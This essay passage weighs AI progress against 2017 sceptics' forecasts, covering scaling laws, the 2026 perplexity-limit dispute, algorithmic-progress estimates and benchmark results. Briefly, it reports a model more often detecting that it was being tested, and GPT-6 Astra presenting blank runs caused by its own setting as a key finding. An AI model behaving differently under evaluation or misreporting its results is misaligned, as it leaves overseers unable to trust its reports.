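Multiplying computing power by a thousand lowers total loss by only 8%, from 1.94 to 1.78. But people use language models for what they can do, and loss is loosely related to that.

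Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens are easy or unimportant for any given task. A model can therefore gain a valuable skill, such as detecting the one wrong sign in a page of algebra, with little change in its loss. Getting better at predicting the phrasing of advertisements could lower the loss by just as much.

Small improvements at each step can also make a large difference on long tasks. A program that has to get 100 steps right in a row will finish 13% of the tasks if it succeeds at each step 98% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. So diminishing returns in loss may or may not mean diminishing returns in ability, and we can't tell which from the scaling law alone.

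The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, is a more direct measure. After the first reasoning models (which write out their working before they answer) appeared in September 2024, the best score rose by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Training compute has grown exponentially while the score has risen in a straight line, which resembles the results for chess. But the index, like Elo, is a log-odds scale. The rise also reflects better methods, so the 14 points a year don't measure the return on computing power alone.

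The change of pace in 2024 also shows what the scaling law leaves out. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In a second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the model for solving problems, writing working code and being a useful assistant. Pretraining loss, the quantity in the formula, doesn't depend on the second stage. Reasoning models also use more computing power each time they answer a question, and figures for training compute don't include it.

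### The dispute over perplexity

These questions gained some practical importance in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure for AI developers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a model with a perplexity of 7 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits and to cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

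To support the proposal, he published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code, which the models had not seen in training. AI companies normally keep such figures secret. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

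Nobody can predict from these figures what those abilities will be. Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. According to the same article, OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Much of the progress users noticed in those years came from the second stage of training and from reasoning.

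*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data and finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The 2022 formula instead predicts that, if computing power grows steadily, each year's fall will be smaller than the last. Either OpenAI suddenly put much more computing power into pretraining, or its methods improved, or the measurement is flawed. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the last of these. OpenAI admits that its set of test code is small, but according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, this probably doesn't explain the curve.

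Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the company's answer on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan had led the work on the 2020 scaling law. He calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but he had three objections to using loss as a limit.

His main objection is that loss misses much of what makes models capable. The figures below, reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), compare pretraining loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two companies measure loss on different text, so their losses aren't comparable.

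| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely moved. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Loss and capability also moved differently during 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell suddenly but the capability scores did not speed up nearly as much.

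But large differences in loss are still informative. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released, has a loss of 0.237 and a score of 179.4. An unreleased model from November 2026 has a loss of 0.225 and a score of 186.3. Over several years, models with much lower losses also have much higher scores. Loss is misleading over short periods or when comparing models trained in different ways.

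Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model. The developer would give up very little by doing so, because customers don't pay for pretraining loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, and minus the logarithm of zero is infinite, so the model's loss would be infinite even if it were extremely capable. An auditor would catch this trick but might miss subtler ones.

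The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. He reports that among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining had lower misbehaviour scores in automated tests, from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. He is right to treat this as preliminary, because the largest model was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested.

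Pachocki had already conceded much of this. Larsen and colleagues list the difficulties he named: comparing companies, connecting loss to practical tests, accounting for progress outside pretraining, and not knowing the lowest possible loss. The two men disagree more about how much weight to give loss than about what it measures.

Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure the progress that loss doesn't capture, using models whose parameters anyone can download. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rise about half as fast as among the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that also holds for the leading companies, which he considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Some of the progress at fixed perplexity comes from reinforcement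 learning and longer reasoning, which also take computing power.

Kaplan has objections to loss as a metric, but in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, he calls it "a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute". Gopher and Chinchilla support his preference for loss, because they were trained with the same computing power but ended up with different losses. His objections also have support, since GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but very different abilities.

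## Did progress since 2017 come from computing power or from new ideas?

Bundy's first premise was that AI needs new algorithms and concepts as well as faster machines, and Dubhashi and Lappin agreed. AI has had both since 2017, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists computing power, algorithmic advances and data as the inputs to progress. It adds that an algorithmic advance may reduce the computing power needed for a task or make a new ability possible. Researchers have mostly measured the reductions, because a new ability has no earlier computing requirement to compare with.

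### The transformer

In June 2017, four months after the two viewpoints appeared, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues) introduced the transformer. Most language systems until then were recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and, after each token, update a list of numbers that serves as their memory. The best-known type was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), introduced in 1997, which has filters that control what stays in the memory.

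As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, a recurrent network can't calculate its memory after the fifth token until it has finished with the fourth. A passage of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps in a row, and extra processors can't reduce that number. The memory also tends to lose what came early in a long passage.

For each token, a transformer calculates how relevant the other tokens are and takes a weighted average of the information they carry, instead of keeping a running memory. Researchers call this attention. To continue "The keys to the old wooden cabinet", a language model might give "keys" a weight of 0.7 and "cabinet" 0.1, and so predict "are" rather than "is". Training adjusts how the network calculates these weights. During training, the network doesn't have to finish processing one token before it starts the next, so a chip can process all the tokens in a 1,000-token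 passage at once.

This requires more comparisons. A passage of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs, and one of 2,000 tokens has four million. But graphics chips contain thousands of small processors that work simultaneously, so they can do a lot of arithmetic quickly as long as the steps don't have to happen in order.

Researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks by 2015. Vaswani and colleagues showed that the network did better without the recurrent part. Their model beat the best previous English-to-German translation systems by more than two points on BLEU, a score for similarity to human translations, and took much less time to train.

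Lappin ranks new network designs above better chips and more data as causes of the recent rise of AI. The transformer partly supports this ranking, because better chips alone would not have produced it. But much of its value came from making good use of chips, so it doesn't clearly show that ideas mattered more than hardware.

### From labelled data to reasoning

Dubhashi and Lappin had complained that deep learning needed large amounts of labelled data. Pretraining removed most of that need. A model that learns to predict the next token needs no labels, because the right answer is already in the text. Developers could therefore train a model on much of the internet, then adapt it to particular tasks with far fewer labelled examples.

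Researchers had trained networks to predict words long before 2017, but the idea became much more valuable once transformers and large clusters of chips made it worthwhile to train on billions and then trillions of tokens. Progress still takes human effort. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning.

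Reinforcement learning, which Dubhashi and Lappin had thought too primitive for complex tasks, has a similar history. To train a reasoning model, developers give it problems with checkable answers, such as math exercises. The model writes many attempts, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely.

Reinforcement learning only works if some attempts succeed. A model that solves a problem once in a million tries has about a 0.1% chance of any success in 1,000 attempts, so it has almost nothing to learn from. One that succeeds 5% of the time gets around 50 successes. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that reinforcement learning began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. Epoch AI similarly says that reasoning training would plausibly have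 been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained roughly as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute, though they cost more to run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that reasoning training probably caused the largest single leap of the last few years. It also reports that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones under this training, but says nobody has measured the effect of scale cleanly.

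### "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for computing power in his March 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first, but progress stalls, and a method based on search or learning overtakes the program as computers get faster. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, deep search beat programs that relied on human knowledge of the game.

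The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in "A Better Lesson". He argued that human ingenuity had moved into designing networks and preparing their training data. Networks that recognise images, for instance, work well partly because their designers built in the fact that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left of the picture. He also doubted that computing power would keep getting cheaper as it had.

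Brooks was right that someone has to invent the general methods. The LSTM, like the transformer, was a general method that learned from data, but it made much poorer use of extra computing power. Sutton's essay is about which ideas last, not whether new ideas are needed, and the evidence since 2019 mostly supports him on that. Bundy expected general AI to require common sense, which nobody knew how to program, but language models acquired a good deal of it without anyone programming it in.

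In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models imitate what people say and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. He doubts that they are a case of the bitter lesson, because they use enormous computing power but also absorb a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn continually from experience to overtake them. Reasoning training partly addresses his criticism, since the model learns from its own successes and failures. It doesn't address the complaint that most of the learning stops when the developer releases the model.

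### Measuring algorithmic progress

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to put a number on the contribution of ideas. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, amount of training text and prediction error on standard texts. They then took the 2022 scaling law and let each parameter and each token count for more in later years:

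N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

- N and D are the actual numbers of parameters and training tokens.
- N_eff and D_eff are the numbers that a model from the reference year would need to do equally well.
- Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is the reference year.
- a and b are the rates of progress, which the researchers estimated from the data.

Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D). If better methods increase the effectiveness of each parameter at rate a and of each token at rate b, effective compute grows at rate a + b. For example, if both double in effectiveness every 16.8 months, effective compute doubles every 8.4 months.

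Ho and colleagues found the same. The computing power needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), or fell about 2.7-fold a year, much faster than Moore's Law. If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods were worth about a 22,000-fold increase in computing power, while the computing power actually used grew about a million-fold. Depending on the models compared, growth in computing power and data accounted for 60% to 95% of the gains, and better methods for the rest.

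The formula's main weakness is that it assumes progress depends only on the date. Some developers have better methods than others, and if those developers also use more computing power, the formula can attribute progress to the wrong cause. The economist Parker Whitfill calculated that true progress might be as much as nine times slower than estimated. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. The formula also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of computing power in a small model as in a large one.

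### A method that pays off at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that last assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models, removed innovations one at a time, and measured how much more computing power the models then needed. Most of the innovations cut the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, cut it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7. Even with generous estimates for improvements they didn't test, the total factor stayed below 100, far below 22,000.

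They found much of the missing gain by training both designs at different sizes. Their fitted formulas for the reducible error were:

- transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Here C is the number of operations used in training. Ten times the computing power removes 19% of a transformer's reducible error and 14% of an LSTM's. This difference compounds. Halving the error takes about 1,700 times the computing power for a transformer and about 31,000 times for an LSTM, so each halving makes the transformer's advantage 18 times larger.

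| Size of the transformer's training run | Computing power an LSTM needs for the same error | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 10¹⁵ operations | 7.9 times as much | Small experiments |
| About 3 × 10¹⁶ operations | 29 times | Small experiments |
| Typical of 2017 | 77 times | Extrapolation |

The fitted lines, if extended to smaller amounts of computation, cross at around 10¹³ operations, below which the LSTM would perform better than the transformer. A researcher with a weak enough computer could have tried the transformer and reasonably rejected it.

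Gundlach and colleagues now estimate that new methods reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of performance 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. Two changes that help more in larger training runs account for 88% of this reduction, measured on a logarithmic scale. Replacing LSTMs with early transformers reduced the computation 352-fold for a training run typical of 2023 (1.3 × 10²² operations), and the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text reduced it another 3.7-fold. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total reduction might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's Law would give in ten years.

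The exact figures are not very reliable, because the largest test models had 29 million parameters and the 2023 estimate extends the LSTM results by about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) still uses. The direction of the effect is better supported, because it appears within the experiments themselves.

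Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured pace of progress depends on which older model is used for comparison. Many recent transformers use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only part of the network. As training runs grow, the efficiency of these models seems to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but compared with ordinary transformers it doubles once and then stops improving. Forethought cites later studies that found larger gains from mixtures of experts at larger scales, so the twofold figure may be too low.

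### How much of it was data?

Ho now thinks overall progress, including reasoning training, is around tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. But he doubts that algorithms account for all of it. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are not that different. Like Millidge, he suspects much of the progress came from better training data.

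Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They trained small models using combinations of publicly known training methods and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Newer data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 1.57 a year, or roughly 15 over six years.

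The later collections were larger, and their makers filtered them more carefully, for example by training a program to predict which web pages would improve a model. This is closer to patient engineering, and is neither faster hardware nor the kind of new concept Bundy had in mind.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that the new methods mattered little. Many of these methods keep large training runs from failing, which brings no savings in a small experiment but is essential in a large one. Careful filtering of training text may also matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from mediocre text.

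Some apparent savings in compute come from how people count it. A developer can train a small model to copy a larger one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the larger model's performance for about 3% of the training compute, but that 3% leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

The estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things:

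| Estimate | Period | Yearly fall in computing power for the same performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues: statistical fit | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues: all changes, at the scale of each year | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues: only changes that help equally at every scale | 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold |
| Patel and Han: small experiments | 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |
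| Tadepalli's main source: cost of running open models, after allowing for better chips | 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold |
| Ho's best guess, including reasoning training | Recent years | 10-fold |

At the frontier, progress seems to have come mostly from computing power. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The computing power used in training explained 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. It grew about 5,000-fold at the frontier over the period, while methods shared across the field improved efficiency 7.5-fold. Methods mattered much more for small models. The computing power that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold.

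This is good evidence about why one recent model beats another, but it can't settle whether ideas mattered after 2017. Almost all the models were transformers, so comparing them doesn't show how much the transformer contributed. The compute figures also cover only pretraining, and the data stop in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new.

### When ideas and computing power multiply

The usual way to combine the two inputs is to multiply them: effective compute = efficiency × training compute. If efficiency rises tenfold and training compute a thousandfold, effective compute rises ten-thousandfold. On a logarithmic scale, new ideas account for a quarter of the increase. But that share is a convention, since there is no single correct way to divide a product between its factors. Without the better methods, effective compute would be 90% lower.

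The transformer makes it even harder to separate the contributions of computing power and new ideas, because its efficiency gain itself grew with training compute. Using the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Forethought estimates a gain of 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but only 155-fold from the same ideas if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute, and further improvements have no effect until that compute increases.

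More computing power also makes good ideas easier to find. When a method saves 10% of the computing power in a small test, the gain is hard to tell from luck or careful tuning, but if it saves 90% in a large test, even a clumsy version will stand out. Forethought imagines a world that reached 2026 without the transformer, and argues that even a badly built transformer would outperform an LSTM so clearly that people could hardly miss it.

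The critics of 2017 needed to assume that cheaper computing power would not greatly speed up the search for missing methods, and the history of the transformer and of reasoning training counts against that assumption. But because new ideas depend on computing power, they may stop coming, or at least yield smaller gains, if spending on it stops growing. In 2017 nobody had offered this argument for doubting rapid progress, and it is better than most of the arguments that people did offer.

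### The premise and the timing

The premise that progress needs new algorithms has held up well. Gundlach and colleagues' central estimate is that matching a typical 2023 language model with the methods of 2012 would have taken 3,360 times the computing power. A $10 million training run would have cost more than $30 billion with the older methods, which probably no one would have paid.

It gives much less support to the conclusion that superhuman AI is far off. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year, and at that rate it takes about five years to grow by a factor of 3,360. So even without those ideas, the delay would have been years rather than generations if spending had kept growing, though it probably wouldn't have without good results. In fact, the transformer appeared four months later, and next-word prediction and reinforcement learning already existed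 and mainly needed scale, a better network and a lot of engineering.

Smith had suggested that AI might be one conceptual breakthrough away from general intelligence, and the transformer is the obvious candidate. It fits much of his description, since the design spread through the field within a few years and engineers quickly applied the chips and data they already had. But Smith expected somebody to work out the architecture of human-like intelligence, while Vaswani and colleagues had built a better translation program. Getting from there to the first reasoning models took seven more years, enormous growth in computing power, pretraining on a large part of the internet and a new use of reinforcement learning.

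One could count those as three breakthroughs instead of one. If breakthroughs came once every twenty years on average, three within a decade would have been very unlikely. Either breakthroughs come much more often than that, or these three weren't independent. The second explanation looks at least as likely, because the same growth in computing power made all three effective.

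## Have AI systems stayed narrow?

Bundy did more than describe the AI systems of his day as narrow. *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity* also contains forecasts, and three of them are definite enough to check:

1. Each successful system will do one kind of task and be useless at others.
2. AI will take over human work as a coalition of such systems. People will direct the coalition, notice when one of its members is out of its depth, and deal with the awkward cases.
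3. The areas in which AI is incompetent will shrink but not disappear.

Dubhashi and Lappin made no such forecast, but they contrasted the narrow tasks at which deep learning had succeeded with "more general learning tasks, which require complex reasoning". A single system that could reason about many kinds of problem would therefore count against their view too.

### How one model came to do many tasks

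Bundy's first forecast held for about three years. In May 2020, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Until then, developers usually pretrained a language model on a large body of text and then trained it further on thousands of labelled examples of one task. The resulting model was specialised in that task, and each new task needed another round of training. GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, did not go through the second stage.

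To make GPT-3 translate, the researchers gave it a few English words, each followed by an arrow and its French equivalent, and then one more English word and an arrow. The most likely continuation is that last word's French equivalent, so a good enough predictor of text will produce it. If the text instead lists solved sums and then an unsolved one, the most likely continuation is the answer. The network's connection strengths stay the same throughout, and only the input changes. Researchers call this few-shot learning.

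| Task | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Two-digit addition | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7% | 3.5% | 9.3% |

To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the sums, the team searched its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions. They found only 17, so GPT-3 must have worked out most of the sums somehow. But it hadn't learned addition the way a child does, because it nearly always failed with five-digit numbers. Anyone who knows how to carry a digit can add numbers of any length.

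Specialized systems also still outperformed GPT-3. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests, the best of them scored 89.0 and GPT-3 scored 71.8. On one of the eight, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance. A critic in 2020 could reasonably have called it broad and mediocre, which is what Kelly expected of generalist machines. Developers then trained models to follow instructions, so that users could describe a task instead of giving examples. Larger models and reasoning training improved the quality of the answers.

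A single trained network that translates, adds and answers trivia questions does not fit Bundy's zoo, though a collection of specialists built to one plan still would. Lappin's list of what transformers can do includes spotting abnormalities in X-rays and predicting protein structures, but developers have often built such systems separately, to the same basic plan.

The breadth also doesn't come from a "Big Switch". GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, did include a switch that sends each question either to a quick model or to a slower one that reasons at length. But both models are generalists, and the switch mainly determines how much reasoning each question gets.

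### Mathematics and software

Bundy's field, automated reasoning, develops programs that find and check mathematical proofs. Specialised systems led the field at first. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with one system that wrote proofs in a formal language and another that did only geometry. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English. The philosopher Williams (2026) recalls in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that forecasters with strong track records had given AI a 2.3% chance of a gold by 2025 in a 2022 tournament.

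Williams doubts that superintelligence is imminent, but he thinks sceptics have to account for what has happened since. In 2026, AI produced a computer-checked proof that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Others have independently verified the proof.

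A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Lappin complains that language models can't attend to whether their output is correct, but this complaint matters much less in mathematics, where a checker can reject faulty proofs. A model can write thousands of them as long as it also writes one that is correct.

Few other fields have anything like a proof checker, so success in mathematics may not carry over to them. A machine that was superhuman at proofs but hopeless elsewhere would fit what Bundy expected. But the same models are also good at software, where the length of the tasks they can complete has been doubling every few months. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Lee at Epoch AI, splits the group's Capabilities Index by field. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics and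 164 on software, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, and if the scores for separate fields are on a comparable scale, Astra's software ability was around five months behind its mathematics and under three months behind Fable's software ability. Astra's abilities are uneven, but far less so than those of Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

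Other tests cover more fields. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including biology, law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite doing badly at software engineering. The benchmark covers fields in which its makers expect frontier AI to be most valuable and leaves out others, such as government and real estate, so a high score probably overstates how evenly AI performs across the economy.

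The models can also operate ordinary computer programs. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra filling in forms, updating customer records, analysing scientific data, and building and testing a website. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6% and took around 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor.

### Professional work

Whether AI can do professional work depends heavily on how it is tested. In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, models do realistic tasks from dozens of occupations, and experts compare the results with a professional's. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 reached parity with the professionals not long after the benchmark came out, but that AI's economic effects remained limited.

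Whole projects are harder for AI systems. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance jobs in areas such as architecture, video and web apps, and people judge whether a paying client would accept the result. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent at the index's release succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, nearly twice the rate of the next best model, Opus 4.8. This is rapid progress, but Fable 5 still failed about five projects out of six.

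Epoch AI tested AI models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic. The models had to gather the background information and use tools themselves, and Epoch's researchers graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including newer ones. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on the Capabilities Index. None of the six reached the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

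Meeting 82% of the criteria is less impressive than it sounds if every criterion matters, because failures add up across criteria as they do over the steps of a long task. If a task had ten criteria, treated for simplicity as independent, a model would meet all ten about 1% of the time at 65% per criterion, 14% at 82% and 60% at 95%. It could look close to useful for a long time and then become useful quite suddenly. Hong and colleagues had already seen this happen with one task. They removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Because the test excludes such tasks, its finding that no task passed slightly understates how useful AI is.

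The failures are relevant to Bundy's second forecast. He wanted AI systems to have an internal model of their own limitations, so that they could warn people when a task was beyond them. The systems in Epoch AI's tests often had no such model. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models it was studying. In the November tests, models preferred their own output to better human work.

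People still direct AI systems and catch their mistakes, as Bundy expected. But he wrongly expected those systems to be specialists that could each do only one thing, with people needed to join them up. The same model can plan the experiment, write the code, analyse the data and draft the report, and people supervise it because its work isn't reliable enough. Better reliability would remove the need for that supervision, whereas Bundy's specialists would still need people to join them up however reliable they became.

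### How quickly can AI learn something new?

All these results measure skill. Chollet had argued in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can buy as much of it as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. In simplified form, his formula is:

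intelligence = average over tasks of V × GD / (P + E)

- V is the value of the skill that the system reaches on a task.
- GD is the generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the training examples don't already contain.
- P stands for priors, meaning how much the system knew about the solution before it started.
- E is experience, meaning how much relevant information it took in while learning.

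Suppose two players reach the same standard (V = 1) at a new game with a GD of 0.6. A player with a P of 0.1 and an E of 0.2 scores 2. A player with the same P who needed far more practice, with an E of 0.9, scores 0.6. By this measure, AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol showed enormous skill but much less intelligence, because AlphaGo had played vastly more Go than any person could.

Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the full formula can't be computed exactly, so Chollet built a practical test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation such as "move every shape down until it hits something". The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, which keeps P roughly equal for everyone, and showing only a few examples keeps E small.

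GPT-4o solved about 5% of these tasks in 2024. At the end of that year, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 87.5%, at a cost of thousands of dollars per task. A year later, GPT-5.2 needed about $12 per task, largely because it made far fewer attempts in parallel.

| Version | Year | What the test taker has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | 93.0% (Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026) |
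| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | The same, with more complex rules | 68.8% (Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 2026 | Explore an unfamiliar game without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up (GPT-6 Astra) |

The second version was hard at first. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered a contest based on it and that the best scored 24%. The contest's theme was the "refinement loop", in which a program keeps using feedback to revise its answer to each task.

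ARC's designers release a new version as models catch up with the old one, and they build it from tasks that models still find hard. Scores are therefore likely to drop each time, whether or not there is a fundamental limit on how well AI can combine familiar ideas in new ways. Some researchers have nevertheless taken the lower scores as a sign of such a limit.

ARC-AGI-3 seemed to reveal a large gap in AI systems' abilities. Its simple turn-based games require players to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal by trying things. In May 2026, the best scores were only 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra closed the gap within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in the standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The score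 rose to 99.9% when the software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they took to finish each level. Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way.

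This is the best evidence so far that a language model can learn a new skill from little experience, but it leaves out part of Chollet's formula. Counting actions measures only experience within a game. It omits everything Astra learned beforehand, including from pretraining on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. OpenAI might also have trained it on games resembling the ones ARC Prize had published, which would count as experience too. ARC Prize itself doesn't call Astra general AI, because the games are small and predictable and have a definite goal.

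### Ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The co-authors include Bengio and Marcus, whose work the sceptics of 2017 had relied on. The paper takes ten broad abilities from a standard list used by psychologists who study human intelligence, and gives each a maximum of ten points.

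| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
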